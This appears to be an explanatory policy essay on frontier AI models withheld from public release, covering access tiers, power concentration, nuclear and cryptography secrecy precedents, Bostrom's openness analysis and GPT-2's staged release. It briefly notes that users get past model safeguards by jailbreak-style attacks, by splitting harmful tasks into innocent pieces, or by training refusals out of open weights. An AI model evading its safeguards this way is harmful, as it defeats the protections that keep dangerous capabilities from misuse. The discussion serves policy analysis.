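# Withheld frontier AI models: limits on public release and developers' own use

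## What it means to withhold a model, and who still holds it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies that train such models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually test a new one in-house for some months and then sell access to it. Sometimes they decide against general release because the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case. The developer usually keeps using a withheld model, and governments and chosen companies may get access too.

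A withheld model is a finished or nearly finished model that the general public cannot use, though its developer and selected outsiders can. The practice may spread. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train them at all. Critics worry that a rule meant to keep a dangerous tool from many people may leave it with very few. This concern predates the current models, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks.

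### Forms of access

What people can do with a model depends above all on who has its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without asking the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, though most of their developers keep the training code and data private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026. Publishing weights is irreversible. A hosting platform such as GitHub can take a model down, which stops casual users, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already made.

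Solaiman set out six levels of model release: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through an app, access through the cloud or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Google's Flamingo was at the closed end because outsiders could not query it. OpenAI let customers use GPT-5 through an API and fine-tune it, or train it a little further for their own purposes. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy because there are options in between.

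Safeguarded public access is the usual commercial arrangement. The public never receives the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, monitors use, and checks accounts, and it can tighten any of these safeguards later. Toby Shevlane calls this kind of controlled interface "structured access", and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes its purpose as letting the developer enforce policies on use, monitor what users do, and revoke access.

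Vetted access admits fewer people but often lets them do more. A developer or a government approves particular outsiders to use a withheld model, or a version of a model with fewer safeguards. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to cyber defence and distinguishes three policies: Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. A defender's organisation normally has to be more mature to get access to a more capable model. Part of the paper's concern is that excessive caution would leave some organisations without tools they could have used to defend themselves.

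Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish it from development because a deployed system is already doing useful work. For example, a company that tests a new model for dangerous skills has not yet deployed it, but it has done so internally once its engineers have the model write code for the next training run.

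The in-house version of a model can differ a good deal from the product. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, staff who can rewrite a model's standing instructions, and systems that can change experimental code or launch training runs. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how common each of these is. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment in almost the same words as Kwon and Casper, and acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies arrange it.

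### A ladder of rights

These arrangements combine several rights over a model. Four of them, in roughly rising order of power, are the rights to use the model with its safeguards, to use it without them, to alter or retrain it, and to cut other people off from it. A "right" here means a practical ability, whether it comes from having the weights, a contract or the law.

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than anything on sale. The developer withholds it from the public but uses it in-house, lets a national government examine it, and gives one bank access to it through a programme for defending the bank's own systems.

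| Holder | Use with safeguards | Use without them | Alter or retrain | Cut others off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National government | Yes | For agreed tests | No | Only through law |
| Vetted bank | Yes | Partly: fewer cyber refusals | No | No |
| Ordinary business | No | No | No | No |
| University | No | No | No | No |
| Rival laboratory | No | No | No | No |

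The three organisations in the bottom rows have quite different options, although their rows look alike. The rival laboratory has its own models and computing power and may build something similar by itself. The business and the university can buy whatever older model the developer still sells. The university might also eventually be admitted to the vetted programme, but it has little hope of training a replacement. The rungs need not come in order. The government cannot alter the model without a copy of the weights, yet it may be able to forbid the developer to serve certain customers.

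If the developer then released the model to everyone with safeguards, every entry in the first column would become "yes" and the other columns would stay the same. Many more people could use the model, but the developer would still control it, deciding what it refuses, when to retire it and whose account to close.

If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough computing power gains an entry in the first three columns. The last column nearly empties, including the developer's own entry, because no one can recall the copies. Computing power is a real limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university that could run and fine-tune the released model would still be far from able to build its successor.

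Theft would also change who holds the rights in the table, since anyone who stole the weights would gain the first three. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### The argument that withholding concentrates power

The argument comes in several versions. Put together, they rest on five premises:

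1. Rules stop the general release of models above some threshold of dangerous capability.
2. Those rules leave the developer free to use the model itself.
3. That use gives the developer an advantage.
4. Outsiders cannot soon match it.
5. Nothing else adequately constrains the holder.

If all five hold, a rule against misuse also widens the lead of whoever is already ahead. Any one of them can fail independently of the others, which would weaken or invalidate the conclusion.

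Companies largely set their own rules for when not to release a model. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions, and a capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which new precautions begin. The frameworks differ on when a model can be released. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, Meta's policy was not to release a model at its "High" risk level. Amazon's policy ruled out deploying a model publicly only if it lacked appropriate safeguards, so the delay could be short or very long depending on what counted as appropriate.

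Some of the same frameworks also limit what developers do internally. Meta and OpenAI both had a "Critical" level at which development was to stop, in OpenAI's case until safeguards were sufficient. Below that level, developers have much more freedom. Kwon and Casper find a similar pattern in regulation, where obligations apply mainly when a system is released to outside users.

Proponents of the argument care most about the advantage in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems was speeding up the company's work. This could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic added that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable. Stix and colleagues expect automated research to create a "winner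 takes all" dynamic, since the leading companies would have the best tools for extending their lead. Withholding is also commercially tempting, because, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues, a company has little reason to give competitors the tools that could accelerate its own research.

Whether outsiders can catch up depends on the internal-external gap, the difference in capability or time between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow on both measures. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that as progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months covers a larger difference in capability. He adds that the lag itself may lengthen, because a public release takes a great deal of work (classifiers, cloud partners, lawyers, teaching the model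 to design slides) that doesn't help research inside the company. Testing these predictions requires a common scale, and the usual candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model.

The last premise is the hardest to check. Competitors, courts, governments, employees and outside auditors could all restrain a company with a powerful model, but only if they know what it is doing. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of the usual signals, such as user reports or press coverage. Stix and colleagues fear that power could build up undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. A government is also a less reliable check if it has its own plans for the technology. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the concern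 that officials could use tools such as model review and export controls for purposes beyond safety.

### The case for holding a model back

The first argument for withholding a dangerous model is that general release would give its abilities to a great many people, some of whom have nothing to lose, whereas the developer is one organisation with a reputation, customers and legal liabilities. Safeguards help, but users can get around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models, and users can also break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Such attacks were succeeding less often than before, but still at a high rate. Safeguards are weaker when a model's weights are open, because a malicious user can train the refusals away and the developer can't force a fix onto copies it doesn't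 control.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes, opposes long delays but concedes that holding back the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces the danger in the short term. It also accepts that the best defence against misuse might be to keep public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have better tools, though it considers this expensive and hard to sustain. Withholding a model does not make it safe in the developer's own hands, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

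The restriction may also be brief. Months of in-house testing are normal, and AI Frontiers welcomes them despite its worries about hidden models. If competitors soon reach the same level, withholding a model may give its developer little more than a head start. Daiwa Institute of Research, in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (2026), expects that two-tier access could create disparities between users who have the best models and users who do not. But it does not treat two-tier access as certain, because much depends on when comparable models become widespread and how strict the access controls are.

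Withholding a model can also cost its developer money. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in June, argues that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins. Every week of delay shortens that period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. In December 2026 the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* that he had called the company's latest delays costly. Those delays covered internal launches as well as commercial ones.

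An executive's account of his own company's sacrifices is weak evidence, but Ball's reasoning doesn't depend on it. Patel's more serious reply is that a leading laboratory that expects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, stands to earn much more by getting there first than by selling its current model for a few extra months. Lost revenue is therefore less reassuring if the company has that expectation.

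### Concentrated compared with what?

Whether withholding a model concentrates power depends on the alternative, and people who disagree are often comparing withholding with different alternatives. There are at least four for the hypothetical cyber model.

If the developer had never trained the model, nobody would hold any of the four rights. Compared with that case, training the model and then withholding it creates a new power and gives most of it to one company. This comparison assumes that no one else would have trained such a model instead. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first.

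Release with safeguards is a closer comparison. Compared with that, withholding a model stops ordinary businesses, universities and rivals from using it but doesn't change who controls it. How much that matters depends on which uses the safeguards permit. Patel, who wants these models released, thinks it might be sensible for the public versions to refuse frontier machine-learning research. The public could then use the model for almost everything except the work that is supposed to increase the developer's lead.

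Withholding a model seems to concentrate use and control most when the alternative is releasing open weights, which would have spread both. Of the alternatives, open weights also help attackers most. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends against unrestricted release for the most capable systems and proposes staged or gated access that would preserve many of the benefits of openness.

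Finally, the developer might share the model with several vetted holders, and who controls it would then depend on what the developer shares. Giving ten more banks access on the same terms as the first would add users without giving any of them control. AI Futures Notes suggests that limited sharing of this kind probably misses most of the benefits of public release. A developer could go further and give trusted partners the weights. Alternatively, someone else could decide who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulating bodies administer the tiers of access. This would take much of the power to cut others off away from the company, but whether that power became less concentrated would depend on how many regulators there were and who could overrule them.

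## Secrecy over nuclear weapons and cryptography, 1942–2000

Governments kept things they considered too dangerous to share before AI companies did. The US government tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself from 1942, and in the 1970s a British intelligence agency hid a major advance in cryptography, the science of secret writing. Such secrecy limits who has the knowledge, but as the historian of science Shapin (2021) observes in *Loose Talk*, all secrets are known to somebody.

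The nuclear and cryptography cases can be compared by who kept access, what they did with it, how long they had it to themselves, and what ended their exclusive access. The cases differ a good deal on these points, largely because a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, whereas a cipher can fit on a few sheets of paper.

### The American atomic bomb

Scientists were the first to try to keep nuclear research secret. In 1939 and 1940, physicists who saw that splitting uranium atoms might power a bomb urged their colleagues to stop publishing. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (University of Chicago Press), the standard history, divides the story into three epochs. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review in Physics Today, describes the first as beginning with the scientists' self-censorship.

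The US Army took over development of the atomic bomb in 1942 with the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, split the work into compartments so that most people knew only what their own job required. Tens of thousands of workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to make a bomb without knowing it. Harry Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945. Because of this secrecy, a very small group decided what to do with the weapon. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within a month of the first test in July 1945.

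Britain was a partner in the project. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States agreed to pool their research, and each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapon.

After the war, the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave control of the technology to a new Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Companies could run those plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Researchers could have small amounts of the material, but the Commission had to take it back from anyone who misused it.

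The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Unlike most government secrets, Restricted Data was secret without an official having to classify it, and people later described it as "born secret". Congress had started more openly, with a bill that included a section on the "Dissemination of Information", but a section on the "Control of Information" replaced it before Truman signed the bill, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. D'Agostino (2021), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explains that the bomb seemed such a singular threat that keeping it secret required its own legal category. Anyone who passed on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could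 face the death penalty.

Congress worried about concentration among private firms. The Act required the Commission to issue non-exclusive licences for peaceful uses, and to refuse or restrict any licence that might help create a monopoly. It also required the Commission to distribute enough material for widespread independent research, in amounts too small for a weapon. This is a fairly close precedent for vetted access. But the anti-monopoly clause applied only to licensees, and Congress gave the Commission itself a monopoly over the most dangerous activities.

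The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year, and the president could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb) explains that the military had custody of nearly all the weapons from the Eisenhower administration onward, but still could not use them without the president's authority. In terms of the ladder of rights, custody of a weapon was now separate from permission to use it.

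### Britain, the Soviet Union and the end of the monopoly

The Act made no exception for wartime partners. It barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. It also prohibited exchanging information with other nations, even about industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain and Canada had contributed technology and people to the project, and according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia entry, their exclusion caused a substantial rift between Britain and the United States. In 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952.

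By then the American monopoly was over. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Groves had thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years.

Espionage was part of the reason. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was close to a copy of it. Historians disagree about how much time this saved. A common guess is a year or two, since the Soviet Union had capable physicists of its own and finding enough uranium was one of its main difficulties. Fuchs had authorized access to Los Alamos, and he had already passed on the design when the 1946 Act cut off the British government.

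The United States seems to have gained less influence from its four-year nuclear monopoly than one might expect. It had only a handful of bombs at first, and the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but it and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether inspections or disarmament should come first.

Withholding information from allies made less sense once rivals had the bomb. In October 1951 the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the Commission to share some Restricted Data with other nations under conditions that included a decision by the president. Full cooperation with Britain on weapons resumed in 1958, after Britain showed it could build a hydrogen bomb without help.

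Secrecy about the information itself kept eroding. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland, who had no security clearance or access to Restricted Data, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb for an article in *The Progressive* magazine. The government went to court to stop publication but eventually dropped the case. *Physics Today* raises the possibility that the government may have leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress his drawings. Anyone who read the article would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb, and those materials were much harder to get than the published information.

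### Five recognised nuclear states

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then, so no other country can qualify.

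Under the treaty, the nuclear states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them (Article I). The other states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II), and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting material from peaceful uses (Article III). The treaty does not require these inspections in the nuclear states.

In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for that purpose. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an early end to the arms race.

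This bargain is quite lopsided. Countries without the bomb take on a duty that starts at once and is verified by inspectors, while the nuclear states only have to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline or inspections. Any of the five nuclear states can also block an amendment, since amendments need the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. The treaty was originally to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to renew it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the countries without the bomb gave up the chance to make a future renewal conditional on disarmament, though they can still leave on three months' notice.

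Still, the treaty may well have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build bombs. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises together have far fewer weapons than they did in the 1980s, but China's arsenal has grown and none of the five has disarmed. A small group of countries, most of them recognised by the treaty, has now held the bomb for several decades, much longer than the four years or so that the United States held it alone.

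### A secret discovery at GCHQ

Cryptography was also largely confined to governments for much of its history. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first needed a shared secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. This was a huge job for armed forces with thousands of radios.

James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protected British communications. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication without a shared secret was so obviously impossible that nobody had a reason to look for it. A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller would not need a key. This worked because the recipient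 took part in the encryption. In January 1970, Ellis proved that ordinary messages could in theory be encrypted the same way.

He could not find a practical method, and left that to better number theorists. Clifford Cocks supplied one in a secret note of November 1973. As Cocks (1973) describes it in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, multiplies them, and sends the product *N* to the sender. The sender turns the message into a number *M* and computes

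*C* = *M*ᴺ mod *N*,

which means raising *M* to the power *N* and keeping the remainder after dividing by *N*. The sender then transmits *C*. If *P* is 5 and *Q* is 7, for example, *N* is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. A recipient who knows the factors 5 and 7 can easily turn 18 back into 2. An eavesdropper knows only 35 and 18, and must factorise 35 first. That is trivial here, but nobody has found a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

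A couple of months later another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different approach, which he later simplified. Two people agree on a public number *x* and each choose a secret number, *a* and *b*. They exchange *x*ᵃ and *x*ᵇ (again as remainders), and each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number. Both end up with *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key.

GCHQ did not disclose any of this publicly until December 1997. Schneier (1998) notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that it was still unclear whether the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had developed public-key methods before hearing about them from the British or the press. According to the web page *NSAM 160*, Bobby Inman claimed as NSA director that the agency was ten years ahead of the academics, but he gave no evidence.

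GCHQ does not seem to have made much use of its discovery, although Ellis's account deliberately leaves out specific applications. Schneier argues that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Soldiers exchange messages within a chain of command and rarely need to communicate securely with strangers, whereas businesses need to all the time. He adds that the British never thought of digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message. Ellis says he started from the problem of managing keys, so Schneier goes too far in writing that the British did not see their method as a solution to it. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, said that the expense of computer processing had also made early development difficult.

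Academics then made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested public-key cryptography in 1976, and that November they published a key exchange almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim that it had invented the methods in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

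These ideas mattered far more in public than they had in secret. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes public-key cryptography and digital signatures as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. Ellis seems to have agreed. The Irish Times's *Crypto Wars* reports that when he met Diffie in 1982 he told him, "you did more with it than we did", but he did not reveal the secret. GCHQ's exclusive knowledge had ended six years earlier, so by then it had given up only the credit.

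### Export controls on encryption

Once the mathematics was public, the American government tried to limit who could get software that used it. US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the engineers' association IEEE, warned it in a letter that publishing papers on cryptography might break the export rules. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The National Academies recount in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) that the IEEE held its symposium anyway, though some professors presented their students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. The government took no action, and Inman denied that the NSA had tried to suppress research.

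The export rules let Americans use strong encryption at home while preserving some of the NSA's ability to read foreign messages. A State Department official explained that if encryption spread, foreign intelligence targets would find it easier to deny the US government information. But it was difficult to keep strong encryption inside the country because software moves so easily.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, tested the export rules with a small encryption program called Snuffle. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fixed-length output. Bernstein considered this distinction absurd, since Snuffle turned a hash function into a cipher in fewer than four printed pages of code. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, his instructions for it and his academic paper, though it later exempted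 the paper. He sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (May 1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. It found that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express ideas to one another, and that the export rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The rules counted putting source code on the internet where foreigners could reach it as exporting it. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not challenge the final decision in court. The judges also cited evidence that software vendors kept quiet about their dissatisfaction because they depended on the regulators for licences.

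Bernstein's victory was incomplete, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling. The government then changed its rules in January 2000 to allow the export of publicly available encryption source code without a licence, as the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* describes. The case went back to the lower court, which ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

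The executive branch ended the controls itself, as it faced a lawsuit and an internet economy that needed encryption. The restrictions had also become rather pointless. The journalist Steven Levy said in The WELL's *Inkwell* that until late 1999 companies could not export mass-market software containing DES, a US government encryption standard from the 1970s. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had broken DES with a machine that cost a little over $200,000.

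### The anthrax letters of 2001

Keeping dangerous things from the public does little to stop misuse by people who are allowed to handle them. Fuchs was one example, and the anthrax attacks of 2001 may be another. In September and October of that year, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The evidence included several unusual mutations shared by spores in the letters and spores in a flask that Ivins looked after. In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed the science. It found the results consistent with the flask being the source, but disputed the Justice Department's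 claim to have identified the flask conclusively. It also said that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty.

If the FBI was right, the attacker's job was to protect people from anthrax. The US government spent far more on biodefence after the attacks, and as a result more authorised people worked with dangerous pathogens. That may have been worthwhile, but it's an uncomfortable response to a crime that an authorised person probably committed.

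### What carries over to AI

AI resembles each of these technologies in part. Training a frontier model is a bit like making plutonium, because both require very expensive facilities that use a great deal of power and that outsiders can often see. But a trained model is a computer file, and its owner may never notice that someone has copied it. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by weighing what remains, but no equivalent check exists for model weights. Data centres are also harder to police than enrichment plants, because one that trains a dangerous model may look just like one that serves ordinary customers. Controls on chips could therefore slow a rival that has to train its own model, but they would do much less to hinder someone who steals one.

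It is harder to say how long an AI company's lead should last by analogy. The gaps in the earlier cases varied a lot.

| Advance | First holder | Next known holder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA-type encryption | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
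| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | GCHQ, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is too short, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. The list is also biased, since a secret that nobody ever rediscovered would not appear in it. AI companies have some advantages in catching up that the Soviet Union lacked in 1945. They hire from the same pool of researchers and know roughly how their competitors' models work. They also tend to hear about a withheld model, so they learn that its abilities are achievable. Ellis had found that believing something was impossible could be enough to stop people looking for it.

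The encryption dispute may be the closer guide to regulation, and the US government turned to export controls again in June 2026, this time for AI. The boundary problem that Snuffle exposed is probably worse for AI models, because a model needs much the same skills to find security flaws as to program well. Like the software vendors, a company that relies on an official or a developer for access to a model has a reason not to criticise them. The constitutional argument may not apply as well to AI, because the Ninth Circuit declined to say whether its reasoning covered object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, and model weights are even harder for a person to read.

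Governments were the first to hold the bomb and GCHQ's discovery, whereas companies are the first to hold AI models. A company loses money while it keeps a product off the market, a pressure GCHQ never faced, so commercial secrecy might not last as long. But private companies have no built-in equivalent of the 1946 Act, which made the holder of the most dangerous technology answer to a president and Congress. Public ownership would provide that accountability, but it would also give the models to the government, which already controls the army.

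An AI model also differs from these earlier technologies because it can work on its own successor. The atomic bomb became a component of the hydrogen bomb but did not help physicists design it, and Cocks's method did not help GCHQ find the next one. A developer that keeps a model to itself might therefore see its lead grow in the time it took the American lead of 1945 to run out.

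## Staged release and the first objections, 2017–2024

In the mid-2010s the leading AI companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, published much of their research and regularly presented their latest work at conferences. A new laboratory named itself OpenAI to signal its openness. By 2023 OpenAI was selling access to a model, GPT-4, whose size it would not disclose. People had worried about concentrated power before that change. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of leaving the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, in the hands of a few.

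### Bostrom on sharing and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether developers should promptly release their source code and publish their algorithms. He judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design very advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever holds such AI uses it for the common good.

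Openness could help with the political problem by making it harder for one developer to get far ahead and keep the benefits for itself. Elon Musk gave much the same reason for co-founding OpenAI.

But a closer race makes the control problem harder. Suppose a leading developer has a working system and needs six more months to make it safe. It can wait if its lead is long. If a dozen rivals are a few weeks behind, stopping means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The developer would face the same difficulty if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

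Who gains from openness also depends on what is scarce. When everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours people and states that are already rich. If the missing ingredient is an idea, openness can instead help a small group to win. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which advanced AI requires *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any one of them at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability

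*p* = 1 − *e*⁻ʳʸ

and finds all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. For a team of *n* researchers, the probability of finding a given idea is *q* = 1 − *e*⁻ʳⁿʸ, and the probability of finding them all is *q*ᵏ.

For example, if *p* is 10%, a team of ten has a *q* of about 65%. If the project needs three ideas and nobody shares, the team succeeds about 28% of the time and the lone researcher 0.1% of the time, a ratio of 276 to 1. If everyone already knows two of the ideas, the chances are 65% and 10%, and the ratio falls to 6.5 to 1. Openness therefore gives small groups a much better chance of making the final breakthrough, and one of them might then take control. In practice, computing power has become a major barrier, so sharing ideas has probably helped small groups less than it does in this model.

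Bostrom also saw dangers in spreading power widely. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, someone is more likely to use it if many independent actors hold it. He tentatively concluded that even the political effects of a closer race were negative on balance if the goal is to minimise the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might reasonably prefer the closer race, because it makes those people more likely to share in the benefits.

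He was much more positive about openness on safety methods, goals and plans. He suggested that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which gets clearer feedback, so outsiders' views on safety are especially useful. A developer could be open in these ways while withholding its model.

A developer could also share its work early on and stop when the race became dangerous. But Bostrom pointed out that nobody can rely on a reversible policy as a promise to share advanced AI later.

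### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email, and automate abuse on social media.

OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters (essentially the model's weights). It released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger versions tended to write better, so OpenAI could study the effects of a weaker version before releasing a stronger one. The company also hoped that researchers would use the time to find ways to detect machine-written text, and that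 the public would become a little more suspicious of what it read.

Four research partners got access to the larger models in the meantime. Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. OpenAI gave partners the model under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface for generating text, or both.

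This was an early form of vetted access, and OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors might otherwise hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear that the developer would end their access.

By November OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse. It had monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had prompted much of this discussion. The company found a few explicit plans for misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could easily miss skilled criminals or governments,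 and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

It is hard to tell from this whether the delay was necessary. It may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to interest serious propagandists. The model seems harmless by today's standards. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the full version in a day for less than $700.

Even in 2019, OpenAI didn't have this capability to itself for long. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that building one was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his model after talking to other researchers. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on secrecy once it had described the model and released a smaller version. Nine months of privileged access gave OpenAI little obvious power,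 since GPT-2 was not capable enough to do much AI research.

### The gradient of release

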